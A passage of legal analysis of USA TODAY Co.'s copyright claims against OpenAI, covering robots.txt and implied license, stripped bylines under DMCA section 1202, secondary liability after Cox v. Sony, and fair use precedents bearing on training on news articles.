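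Wikimedia has an unusual interest in the question because it already lets anyone copy Wikipedia. Its license requires people who reuse the text to credit the source and to share adapted versions under the same terms. If a chatbot's use of an article is fair use, those conditions don't apply. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) describes Wikimedia's position as a middle ground in which chatbots would need permission to reproduce other people's material. Wikimedia also builds machine-learning tools, which gives it a reason to defend training. Bonk's *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (2026) reports Wikimedia's warning that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web.

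According to Rijo, Wikimedia argues that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" at all, which puts it closer to OpenAI than its position on retrieval suggests. The publishers want to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring their articles, whatever it did with them afterward. If Wikimedia is right, a court would consider only the later use, such as training a model or answering a question.

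*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on November 6. Hendrix lists Wikimedia's brief as neutral. Approval means that Stein will consider the arguments, not that he agrees with them. Rijo noted that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs in October and left out Wikimedia's. Neutrality alone doesn't explain the omission, because OpenAI quoted the law professor Matthew Sag, whom Hendrix also lists as supporting neither party.

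A ruling that followed Wikimedia's position would strengthen USA TODAY Co.'s claims over the GPT-5.6 answers but badly weaken its claims over WebText and Common Crawl. A prominent credit might satisfy Wikipedia's license, but it would not give newspapers the money they want for reporting.

### Robots.txt and implied permission

OpenAI's fallback argument is that publishers gave it permission by not telling it to stay away. The argument depends on robots.txt, a text file in which a publisher names a crawler and lists the pages it should avoid, with a single slash covering the whole site. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's training crawler ignored robots.txt. The file can't block a crawler, so a publisher that wants to do that has to set its server to refuse requests, for example from the internet addresses that OpenAI lists for its bots.

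OpenAI uses different names for bots with different jobs, so a publisher can refuse some and allow others. GPTBot collects training data, while ChatGPT-User fetches pages when someone asks a question. OpenAI announced ChatGPT-User in March 2023 and said the bot would obey robots.txt. According to PPC Land, *Times* employees discussed the announcement nine days later, on April 1, but the paper waited nearly a year to block the bot. The Intercept blocked it in January 2024. OpenAI says that until publishers acted, it was entitled to infer that they consented.

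Courts sometimes infer a license from conduct. In *Field v. Google* (2006), the lawyer Blake Field posted his writing online knowing that Google would store copies and show them to searchers, and that a simple instruction would prevent this. He left the instruction out and then sued. A Nevada judge held that he had given Google an implied license. OpenAI also relies on *De Forest Radio v. United States* (1927), in which the Supreme Court found an implied patent license. But the patent holder in that case did much more than stay silent. It told the government that it would not interfere and helped it with information and drawings.

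The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, so a company needs permission before it copies. They also say they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. A Manhattan judge accepted a similar argument in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), which involved a service that copied news articles and sent excerpts to paying clients. She rejected an implied license based on robots.txt because it would shift the burden of preventing unauthorized copying onto the owner. OpenAI answers that Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, so the judge assumed the file could only allow or refuse all crawling. OpenAI's separate bots let publishers make finer choices. Neither *Meltwater* nor *Field* binds Stein.

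Both sides can use the history of publishers blocking OpenAI's crawlers to support their case. OpenAI's brief cites a finding by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, that 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking the crawlers by the end of 2023. Publishers clearly knew how to object. But since nearly half of these sites objected within months, it is hard to treat the silence of the rest as consent, especially as some may have wanted links from ChatGPT without wanting it to reproduce their articles.

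OpenAI's own figures also make it difficult to infer consent from a publisher's failure to block ChatGPT-User. More than 96% of the disputed Browse copies were Bing snippets from an index that Microsoft's bingbot built. Blocking ChatGPT-User would have stopped OpenAI from fetching pages, but not necessarily from receiving those snippets. To stop the snippets too, a publisher might have had to block bingbot and risk disappearing from Bing's ordinary search results.

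Stein's "keep off the grass" ruling in the Ziff Davis case addressed whether OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier, so it doesn't mean that a website without such a sign has licensed its articles. Even if the website had, the license might cover visiting and linking to a page but not reproducing it in an answer.

The argument over USA TODAY Co.'s articles will depend on when each of its papers blocked which bots. OpenAI claims an implied license only for the period before a publisher blocked it, and GPT-5.6 came more than three years after the ChatGPT-User announcement. If the *Tennessean* was blocking the bot when GPT-5.6 produced the answer in Exhibit B, OpenAI would have no such license and would have to explain where it got the text, which might have come from Bing or another site that carried the same story. If the paper was still letting the bot in, OpenAI will ask why a company that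 objected to retrieval had not blocked it by adding two lines to a text file.

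## Claims over removed credits and over users' copying

Besides its main claim of direct copying, USA TODAY Co. alleges that OpenAI removed credits, such as bylines and copyright notices, from its articles, and that OpenAI is liable when ChatGPT's users infringe. The claim over credits became easier to bring on December 4, 2026, when an appeals court revived a similar suit by two news sites. The claim over users' copying matters more than it did a year ago because the Supreme Court narrowed the main alternative to it in March.

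### What a publisher must prove about removed credits

Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects copyright management information, which can even include terms of use, according to Crouch's (2024) patent law blog post *Raw Story v. OpenAI*. Crouch considers some claims under this section among the weakest that copyright owners have brought against AI companies.

The difficulty is in what a plaintiff has to prove. A newspaper suing under section 1202(b)(1), the part about removal, must show that:

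- it conveyed the information along with its article;
- OpenAI removed or altered the information without authority;
- OpenAI did so intentionally;
- OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

The last two are separate mental states. For example, an archivist who deletes photographers' names from licensed pictures to save space intends the deletion but has no reason to expect infringement.

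In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), BuzzFeed had published a news photograph with a law firm's name where the photographer's credit belonged. The Second Circuit held that concealing its own infringement, rather than someone else's, was enough to make BuzzFeed liable.

### How a byline disappears

A simplified page for the invented *Tennessean* story about the Harlan Street bridge, with an invented reporter, shows how text extraction can lose the credits:

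| Part of the page | Text | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | News, Sports, Obituaries, Subscribe | No |
| Headline | County closes Harlan Street bridge | Often not |
| Byline | Maria Lopez, *The Tennessean* | Often not |
| Article | On Tuesday the county closed the Harlan Street bridge, which for eleven years had carried 9,000 cars a day... | Yes |
| Footer | © 2017 *The Tennessean*. All rights reserved. | No |

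Extraction software typically keeps blocks with a lot of text and few links, such as the body of an article. A byline is only a few words long and often links to the reporter's other stories, so the software may discard it, as it does the menu. The model would then train on text that doesn't show who wrote it or who owns it.

Publishers in the older cases allege that OpenAI used two publicly available tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, to build WebText. Stein, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, summarized their account in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), his April ruling on three of those cases. Dragnet allegedly separates an article from footers and copyright notices, and usually can't identify the author or title. Newspaper allegedly can't capture copyright notices either. But the Center for Investigative Reporting claims that OpenAI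 chose not to extract authors and titles with Newspaper because it wanted the results to match Dragnet's.

This allegation could help either side. If Newspaper could have kept the byline, leaving it out was a decision, not a technical limit. But the publisher itself proposed an innocent motive, which was to make two tools produce matching text.

USA TODAY Co. can make much the same claim about the usatoday.com pages it says were in WebText, and the *Daily News* group's claim has already survived a motion to dismiss. For Common Crawl and OpenAI's later datasets, USA TODAY Co. would need evidence about whichever scripts OpenAI used.

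### Whether OpenAI meant to remove it

In their October 2026 brief, the publishers in the five news cases argued that OpenAI's extraction tools were designed to strip credits, according to PayAuthors. OpenAI says its scripts look for readable text to keep, not for credits to delete. It calls any lost credit a "side effect" and says a model trained on raw page code would mostly produce illegible code.

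That is a good reason to remove the code, but not a headline, which is ordinary English. OpenAI's better argument is that the law requires more than knowing that credits will disappear. Congress used "intentionally" for the removal and a looser standard, reasonable grounds to know, for the infringement that might follow. A 1995 bill would have covered anyone who "knowingly" removed the information, but Congress did not adopt that wording.

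A recent appeals court decision also supports OpenAI's position. The image company Shutterstock removed hidden data, including credits, from every picture that users uploaded. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), the Second Circuit ruled for Shutterstock because the evidence showed that it did this mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. In August, a federal judge in California dismissed a similar claim against Meta, reasoning that keeping the useful part of a page and discarding the rest does not show intent.

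The publishers can try to distinguish *McGucken*, which binds Stein. Shutterstock removed credits for reasons unrelated to infringement, whereas OpenAI removed them while making copies that the publishers say were infringing. Their case would be much stronger with a message from an OpenAI engineer who wanted the credits removed, but no such message has become public.

The second mental state is harder for the publishers to prove. One of their theories is that removing credits facilitated pretraining, but this works only if pretraining infringes, and fair use is not infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a California judge rejected the idea that Congress would excuse a fair use but impose liability for removing "some boilerplate" in the process. That ruling does not bind Stein, but it fits the wording of section 1202, and he may well follow it.

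The publishers' other theory is that removing credits concealed infringement by ChatGPT. They argue that if the bylines had stayed in the training text, the model would have repeated them along with the articles, and users would have known whose work they were reading. OpenAI replies that users could usually tell anyway. Its expert found the source obvious in 63 of the 68 alleged cases of regurgitation. OpenAI also argues that anyone who prompts ChatGPT with an article's title already knows where the article came from.

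OpenAI also says the publishers' experts ran no experiment to support the theory. They could have trained two small models on the same articles, one with bylines and one without, and compared what each repeated. But the passages OpenAI reports from real conversations were short, and a model that repeats 43 words from the middle of a story won't include the byline above or the copyright notice below.

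The GPT-5.6 answers may not help USA TODAY Co. with its claim over removed credits. If ChatGPT retrieved the articles and linked to them, as OpenAI says it normally does, it is hard to argue that the answers hid their source.

### Whether a missing byline is an injury

A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury, even if Congress has given it a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that their harm had to resemble one that courts had traditionally recognized. The closest was defamation, which requires someone else to see the false statement, so people whose files never left the company could not sue over the false label.

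OpenAI argued that training data is like those unseen files. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon agreed and dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's suit, which was over removed credits alone. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now* quotes her doubt that removing credits "absent dissemination" had any historical counterpart. She also found that the sites had not alleged any actual adverse effects.

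The same month, Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, let The Intercept's nearly identical claim against OpenAI go ahead. Explaining his decision in February 2025, he held that removing an author's credit injures a property right, a kind of harm long familiar from copyright suits, as Loeb & Loeb (2025) reported. He did not mention McMahon's decision, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

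Stein agreed with Rakoff in April 2025. He held that *TransUnion* was different because defamation depends on publication, while copyright protects an author's property. He also found it plausible that removing credits had cost publishers subscription and licensing revenue by hiding infringement. He therefore let the *Daily News* group and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue OpenAI over the removed credits.

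Stein dismissed the *New York Times*'s version of the claim over removed credits because it had not explained how OpenAI removed them. The *Times* had pointed out that ChatGPT's copies of its articles lacked credits, but Stein reasoned that those copies were only excerpts, so the credits could still have been in the training data. He left the *Times* free to try again, and by September 2026 it was again pursuing a claim over removed credits.

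Stein also dismissed the claims against Microsoft, because the publishers had not alleged that Microsoft removed anything. USA TODAY Co. therefore gave up little on this claim by not suing Microsoft. Stein rejected a related claim that ChatGPT distributed copies without credits, because excerpts were not substantially complete copies of the articles. If the GPT-5.6 answers contain whole articles, USA TODAY Co. might have a stronger distribution claim, but PayAuthors' summary mentions only the removal of credits.

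In June 2025 Stein declined to reconsider McMahon's dismissal of Raw Story's case, so two sets of publishers with similar claims got opposite results before the same judge. The Second Circuit heard Raw Story's appeal in March 2026 and vacated the dismissal on December 4, by a vote of 2–1 according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026).

According to Raw Story (2026), the court accepted that extracting text from an article involves reproducing it without permission, which is a traditional form of infringement. The court told the trial court to let the publisher amend its complaint, but did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

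OpenAI can still seek further review. But unless it succeeds, federal trial judges in Manhattan must follow the decision, and OpenAI will have a hard time getting USA TODAY Co.'s claim dismissed for lack of injury. The reasoning may also hurt publishers, though. If the injury comes from copying the article rather than losing the byline, it is easier to argue that fair use should excuse both the copying and the removal of the byline.

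USA TODAY Co. has two practical reasons to bring the claim anyway. A successful plaintiff can recover a separate sum for each violation, in addition to damages for infringement. A publisher must also generally register an article before suing for infringement, but most courts do not require this for suits over removed credits, so the claim could cover articles that the company never registered. The claim is unlikely to help the company if Stein finds pretraining to be fair use, except perhaps where removing credits concealed infringing answers.

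### Liability for what users copy

A business can be liable for someone else's copyright infringement. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), a chain of department stores let another company run its record counters, and that company sold bootleg records. The Second Circuit held the chain liable, even though it didn't know about the bootlegs, because it had the right to supervise the counters and took a percentage of their sales.

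To prove vicarious infringement, the plaintiff must show that the defendant had the right and ability to control the infringement and profited directly from it. Contributory infringement depends on the defendant's role in bringing about the infringement. Until this year, a company could be liable in Manhattan's federal courts if it had reason to know that others were infringing and materially contributed to their infringement. Stein applied that test to OpenAI in April 2025 and let the contributory claims proceed. He pointed to publicized reports of users extracting copyrighted text and to the *Times*'s warnings to the company.

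The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Cox v. Sony* on March 25, 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court held that contributory infringement requires intent. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the defendant induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would not have ruled out other grounds for liability, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

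Few publishers could meet the new test against OpenAI. ChatGPT has obvious lawful uses, and OpenAI discourages requests for copyrighted text by training it to refuse them. By October the *Times* no longer had a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI, and USA TODAY Co. did not bring one.

*Cox* did not change the test for vicarious infringement. An appeals court in Virginia had already thrown out the vicarious verdict because Cox did not profit directly from its customers' piracy, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*. The Virginia decision doesn't bind Stein, but OpenAI can cite it because Cox's customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music, and ChatGPT's subscribers also pay the same whether or not they copy newspaper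 articles.

The publishers would answer that news draws people to ChatGPT. Courts often treat infringing material as a direct source of profit when it attracts customers. Regurgitation is far too rare to attract many users. Retrieval supports the argument better because up-to-date answers are part of what OpenAI sells, but the publishers would have to show that copied expression, and not just the facts, attracted users.

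Control should be easier to prove. Every answer comes from OpenAI's own servers, and the company can refuse a request, filter an answer or close an account. Its evidence that these safeguards keep regurgitation rare also helps show that it can control what users receive.

The publishers must also identify users who infringed. In *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), the Second Circuit rejected a claim over customers' copying partly because West, a legal publisher, could identify no infringer except its own lawyers. Stein distinguished that decision in 2025 because the news cases were still at the pleading stage. If USA TODAY Co.'s own side produced the GPT-5.6 answers, the company will eventually need examples from real users. Some of those users might have their own fair use defense, for instance if they read a single article privately.

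The vicarious claim has had little testing in court. OpenAI did not challenge it in the motions Stein decided in April 2025, and its September 2026 brief has no separate argument against it. For USA TODAY Co., the claim is mainly a fallback. OpenAI might argue, as Perplexity has, that its users make any infringing copies when they type their prompts. If a court agreed, the direct claim over the answers to those prompts could fail, but the publishers could still try to hold OpenAI responsible for its users' copying.

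## Whether training on news articles is fair use

If USA TODAY Co. proves that OpenAI trained its models on the company's articles, OpenAI's main defense will be fair use. The first three fair use factors (the purpose of the use, the nature of the work and the amount copied) depend mostly on what training is for and what news articles contain. Stein's reasoning about them in the older cases is therefore likely to apply to USA TODAY Co.'s papers too. The fourth factor, market harm, depends on evidence about what has happened to newspapers since ChatGPT appeared.

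No federal appeals court has ruled on whether training generative AI is fair use, and the trial judges who have considered the question disagree about much of the reasoning. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question as unsettled in early November.

### What OpenAI used the articles for

Newspapers publish articles for people to read. OpenAI says it trained on them for a different purpose, to "distill broad patterns of human language and facts about the world" so that its models could write new text. According to PayAuthors, the publishers in the older cases reply that training has the same purpose as the original articles, which is to deliver news to readers.

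The two sides are describing different stages, training and use. Suppose OpenAI trained a model on the *Courier Journal*'s coverage of the 2015 Kentucky Derby. During training, software used the articles to get better at predicting words, and nobody read them. Later, someone might ask ChatGPT who won, and the model might answer "American Pharoah" partly because of that coverage. That person could have gotten the same fact from the newspaper. But other people use the same model to debug code and write wedding speeches, and those uses don't compete with the *Courier Journal*.

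The US government wants Stein to look only at the first stage. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed three days before the summary judgment motions, argues that training and answering are separate uses. On this view, an answer that copies an article may infringe, but it has no bearing on whether the training was transformative.

Courts analyze each use separately, but training is hard to judge without considering what the model is for. In the Google Books case, the appeals court found that scanning books was transformative because it made a search tool possible. If a judge ignored everything ChatGPT does after training, little would be left to call transformative. OpenAI itself points to the billion people who use its models. The publishers can reasonably ask the judge to consider ChatGPT's answers about the news as well as the wedding speeches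 it writes.

OpenAI's description of what a model learns is also incomplete. In pretraining, the penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the newspaper's exact next word. If an article says the mayor "resigned" and the model gave most of its probability to "quit", the penalty is high even though the meaning is the same. Training therefore uses a newspaper's expression as well as its facts.

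Learning from the articles' expression doesn't defeat the fair use defense, because the law allows some copying of expression for a new purpose. But it weakens OpenAI's comparison with *Sega v. Accolade*, in which the copier wanted only the unprotected parts of the code. OpenAI wanted facts and grammar, and it also wanted a model that writes well, which the model learned to do from the work of good writers.

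The Justice Department compares training to the way Joan Didion learned to write. As a teenager, she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him money for her later books. The comparison is a good argument against the view that learning from a text is always infringement. It is less helpful for judging a commercial product that answers questions from a billion people, and Didion was not selling access to what she had typed.

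### Whether OpenAI needed a justification

The publishers' argument relies heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of Prince as the basis for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series from the portrait. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series on a magazine cover and paid Goldsmith nothing.

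The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning. The Supreme Court ruled for Goldsmith on the first factor, the only one it considered. Both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation had licensed its picture for money. The Court held that when a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, the first factor will probably count against the copier "absent some other justification for copying".

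Parody is the usual example of a good justification for copying. A comedian who mocks a song has to copy some of it for the audience to recognize the target, but has a much weaker justification for borrowing a famous tune just to avoid writing a new one.

The news publishers say that OpenAI is like the second comedian. They argue that the defendants' own experts admitted that the models did not need news content to generalize, meaning to perform well on text they had not seen before. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes a similar argument by music publishers suing Anthropic, who say the company cannot justify copying song lyrics that it says it had no particular need for.

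OpenAI can answer that Google won even though its search tool didn't need any particular book. But the publishers' argument is about news as a whole, so it is harder to dismiss than an objection about one article.

The experts' admission may also be narrower than the publishers suggest. A model trained without newspapers could generalize well and still contain much less information about city budgets, trials and elections. OpenAI could argue that it needed news articles for those facts.

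That answer creates a problem for OpenAI. Emphasizing facts about the world gives it a good reason to copy news, but makes its purpose look more like a newspaper's. Its purpose looks very different if it emphasizes patterns of language, but blogs and forum posts might have served nearly as well for learning those. OpenAI relies on both arguments, and the publishers will probably try to make it choose one.

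OpenAI justifies its copying by citing *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the Second Circuit explained how it reads *Warhol*. The court listed justifications accepted in earlier cases, including copying that provided "a valuable service to the public" without giving the public access to the copy. That describes pretraining fairly well. But the court required copiers to have a justification, and it ruled against the copier in that case, a website that had republished a photograph. The decision therefore supports the publishers' legal rule but also gives OpenAI a way to satisfy it.

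### What the book-scanning cases allow

Two Second Circuit decisions about scanned books bind Stein, and both favor OpenAI. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a group of university libraries had scanned millions of books so that people could search the full text. A search showed which pages contained a term and how often it appeared, but none of the text. The court called this a "quintessentially transformative use". In *Authors Guild v. Google* a year later, it approved a commercial version that also showed snippets of the text.

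These decisions establish that a company may copy millions of whole works for profit and without permission if it uses the copies for a sufficiently different purpose. Google also offered a tool that charted how often a phrase had appeared in print over the years. That tool is the closest thing to pretraining in either case, because software extracted statistics from entire books and nobody read the copies.

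The search tools, however, gave people information about books, such as which ones mentioned a particular battle, and often helped them find a copy to buy or borrow. A model trained on the *Des Moines Register* uses what it has learned to write new text, sometimes on the same subjects, and doesn't direct readers to the paper's articles unless it also searches the web.

The Second Circuit also said in the Google case that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", and it has since refused to extend fair use much further. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), it rejected a fair use defense from a nonprofit library that scanned books and lent the copies online for free to readers, who used them as they would have used the originals.

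The court has therefore allowed copying books to make them searchable, but not to let people read them for free. Pretraining is closer to search because nobody reads the training copies, although the comparison to *Hachette* is stronger where a model repeats an article. On these precedents alone, OpenAI has the better argument on the first factor, though *Warhol* makes that argument less secure than it would have been in 2015.

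### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The only appeals court to decide a case on AI training ruled against the AI company. The case concerned Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in judges' opinions. A startup called Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those opinions.

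*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross used Westlaw headnotes to train its software. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. Ross then trained its software on the memos, advertised the product as an alternative to Westlaw and won over some of Westlaw's customers.

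In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused to decide the case without a trial. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), he changed his mind and held that copying 2,243 headnotes was infringement and not fair use. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he found that the purpose and market effect of the use favored Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the headnotes and the amount Ross used favored Ross.

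The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which Ross, an aspiring direct competitor, had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose." Ross normally has 90 days, or until late December, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The Ross decision helps newspapers because Ross lost even though its users never saw the headnotes it had copied. Its search engine returned only judges' own words, but keeping the copied text from customers was not enough to make the copying fair. The headnotes were also short and factual, which is how OpenAI describes news.

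But Ross built its product to replace the service it copied from, while ChatGPT does many things that no newspaper does. Ross's software also could not write anything new, and the Third Circuit noted that it was not generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers still expected other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately. The decision doesn't bind Stein, and it would help newspapers much more against a chatbot sold as a news service.

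Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the Third Circuit's decision a disservice to fair use.

Outsiders also argued about justification in that appeal, as they are now doing in Manhattan. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) supported Thomson Reuters and argued that a copier must justify its copying. Newer legal research companies backed Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

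The Third Circuit is open to some fair use defenses. In April 2026, it sided with UpCodes, which had copied technical standards, and found the use transformative. Robertson (2026) noted in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* that AI companies might find that precedent harder to apply than they hoped.

### Bartz, Kadrey and Concord

OpenAI prefers two rulings that California judges issued within days of each other in June 2025. Both cases involved books. According to the law firm Fenwick, both judges found training transformative and held that the authors had failed to show market harm.

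In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), he ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning purchased print books for a permanent digital library. But he did not excuse the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded for that library, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that those claims would proceed toward trial. Anthropic later settled.

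The ruling is a weak precedent for the news cases in one respect. The authors did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot had given anyone infringing copies of their books, so Alsup didn't have to consider how such copies would affect fair use. The newspapers do allege this about OpenAI's chatbot, although regurgitation appears to be very rare.

Alsup's treatment of the library could also help publishers. OpenAI may have kept much Common Crawl text that it never used in training, and it would be hard to defend those copies as training. OpenAI could reply that a developer must collect text before choosing from it, and that it took the articles from public web pages, not pirate sites. That reply is reasonable for copies OpenAI soon deleted, but less so for any it kept for years.

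In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but reluctantly. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but his main concern was market harm, and he rejected Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching children to write. He warned that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful. It meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered the evidence for the right one, he said in a passage quoted by the law firm McDermott.

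EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case. Neither binds Judge Stein, but they still matter because both judges found training transformative despite disagreeing about much else. OpenAI can ask why training on newspapers should be treated differently.

The next ruling may come from *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over song lyrics. In March the publishers asked for a ruling on 499 songs, covering both training and Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic asked for a ruling in its favor in April, arguing that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause Claude to produce any lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the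 music publishers*, 2026). The recording industry's main trade group and other music organizations sought to support the publishers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

At a hearing on October 21, Judge Eumi Lee appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

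No decision had been reported as of early December. On November 4, a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. There is no sign that fair use was the reason.

A win for Anthropic would help OpenAI, because lyrics are far more expressive than most news. A loss would be easier for OpenAI to distinguish from its own case, because models probably memorize songs, which are short and widely repeated online, more often than newspaper articles.

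The table shows how the main rulings treated the first three factors.

| Ruling | Binds Stein? | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HathiTrust* (2014), full-text search | Yes | For fair use | Little weight | For fair use |
| *Google Books* (2015) | Yes | For fair use | Little weight | For fair use |
| *Warhol* (2023) | Yes | Against | Not decided | Not decided |
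| *Ross*, trial court (2025) | No | Against | For fair use | For fair use |
| *Bartz*, training only (2025) | No | For fair use | Against | For fair use |
| *Kadrey* (2025) | No | For fair use | Against | For fair use |

### How factual a news article is

OpenAI should do better on the second factor than Anthropic and Meta did, because news is more factual than novels. OpenAI's brief quotes a copyright treatise that says newspapers "typically contain little expression" and that others should be free to borrow from them liberally. It also helps OpenAI that the articles were already published, because the Supreme Court gave considerable weight to an author's right to decide when to publish in *Harper & Row v. The Nation* (1985).

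The Google Books decision is less helpful to OpenAI on this point. The court said nobody could seriously argue that others "may freely copy and re-disseminate news reports" just because reporters' work is factual. In *Hachette*, the court found that the second factor favored the publishers even though some of the books were nonfiction.

The *Indianapolis Star* published an investigation of USA Gymnastics in 2016 that led women to come forward about the team doctor Larry Nassar. Anyone may report what the paper found, but its reporters chose which accounts to begin with, what to save for later and how to describe people who had trusted the wrong institution. Those choices give the article much more copyright protection than a list of high school basketball scores in the same newspaper.

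Making this distinction for hundreds of thousands of articles would be impractical, so Stein will probably generalize. OpenAI's examples of sports results and snow totals may not represent the articles that mattered most in early training, because the Reddit users whose links supplied WebText probably recommended more investigations and columns than snowfall tables.

The second factor rarely decides a case, and the Justice Department expects it to play little part in this one. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported that the Third Circuit judges spent much of the *Ross* argument on whether the use was transformative and whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw. Stein will probably find that this factor slightly favors OpenAI but give it little weight.

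### Whether copying whole articles matters

If OpenAI trained on a news article, it probably copied all of it. That normally counts against fair use, and the publishers emphasize it. But courts also ask whether the copier took more than it reasonably needed for its purpose. The Second Circuit let HathiTrust and Google copy entire books because a search tool that covered only half of each book would miss half the results.

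OpenAI says the same logic applies to training. A model trained on only the first half of every article would learn less about how articles end and how a long argument stays coherent. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that copying entire books was reasonable for training. The third factor concerns how much of each work the copier took, not how many works, so arguing that OpenAI could have used fewer articles would not help the publishers on this factor.

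OpenAI also relies on the Google Books court's focus on how much text the public could see. In that case, the authors' researchers extracted 16% of a book's text through repeated searches. By comparison, the news publishers' experts recovered at most 4.4% of an article on average.

This comparison is useful but imperfect. Google showed about three lines at a time and permanently blocked parts of every book, so searchers saw only scattered fragments. A model can produce a continuous passage, and even 4.4% of an article could be its entire opening paragraph. However, ordinary users should see much less than the experts extracted.

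Copying even a small part of a work can be too much if that part is the most valuable. In *Harper & Row*, *The Nation* magazine printed about 300 words from President Gerald Ford's unpublished 200,000-word memoir. The Supreme Court rejected its fair use defense, partly because the magazine had taken the heart of the book, Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon. But the magazine chose those words deliberately, whereas OpenAI tries to stop its models from repeating articles.

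The third factor therefore probably favors OpenAI on pretraining, unless USA TODAY Co. shows that newer models repeat much more than the older ones did. OpenAI could still lose the case, as the defendant in *Ross* did despite winning on this factor.

### What the government and the Copyright Office think

The Justice Department calls training "extraordinarily transformative" and compares it to *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google copied part of the Java programming language so programmers could use their existing skills to write Android apps. The Supreme Court ruled that this was fair use, partly because it helped people create new things. The department argues that language models do the same for writers, scientists and small publications. But the Court also stressed that Google had copied functional code, which is further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, and further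 still than newspaper columns.

Much of the government's statement is about policy. The government warns that a ruling against OpenAI would harm national security, and that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licenses. It calls licensing fees "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". These arguments may influence a judge weighing the public benefit of training, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's purpose differed from a newspaper's. The government isn't a party to the case, and Stein does not have to follow its view.

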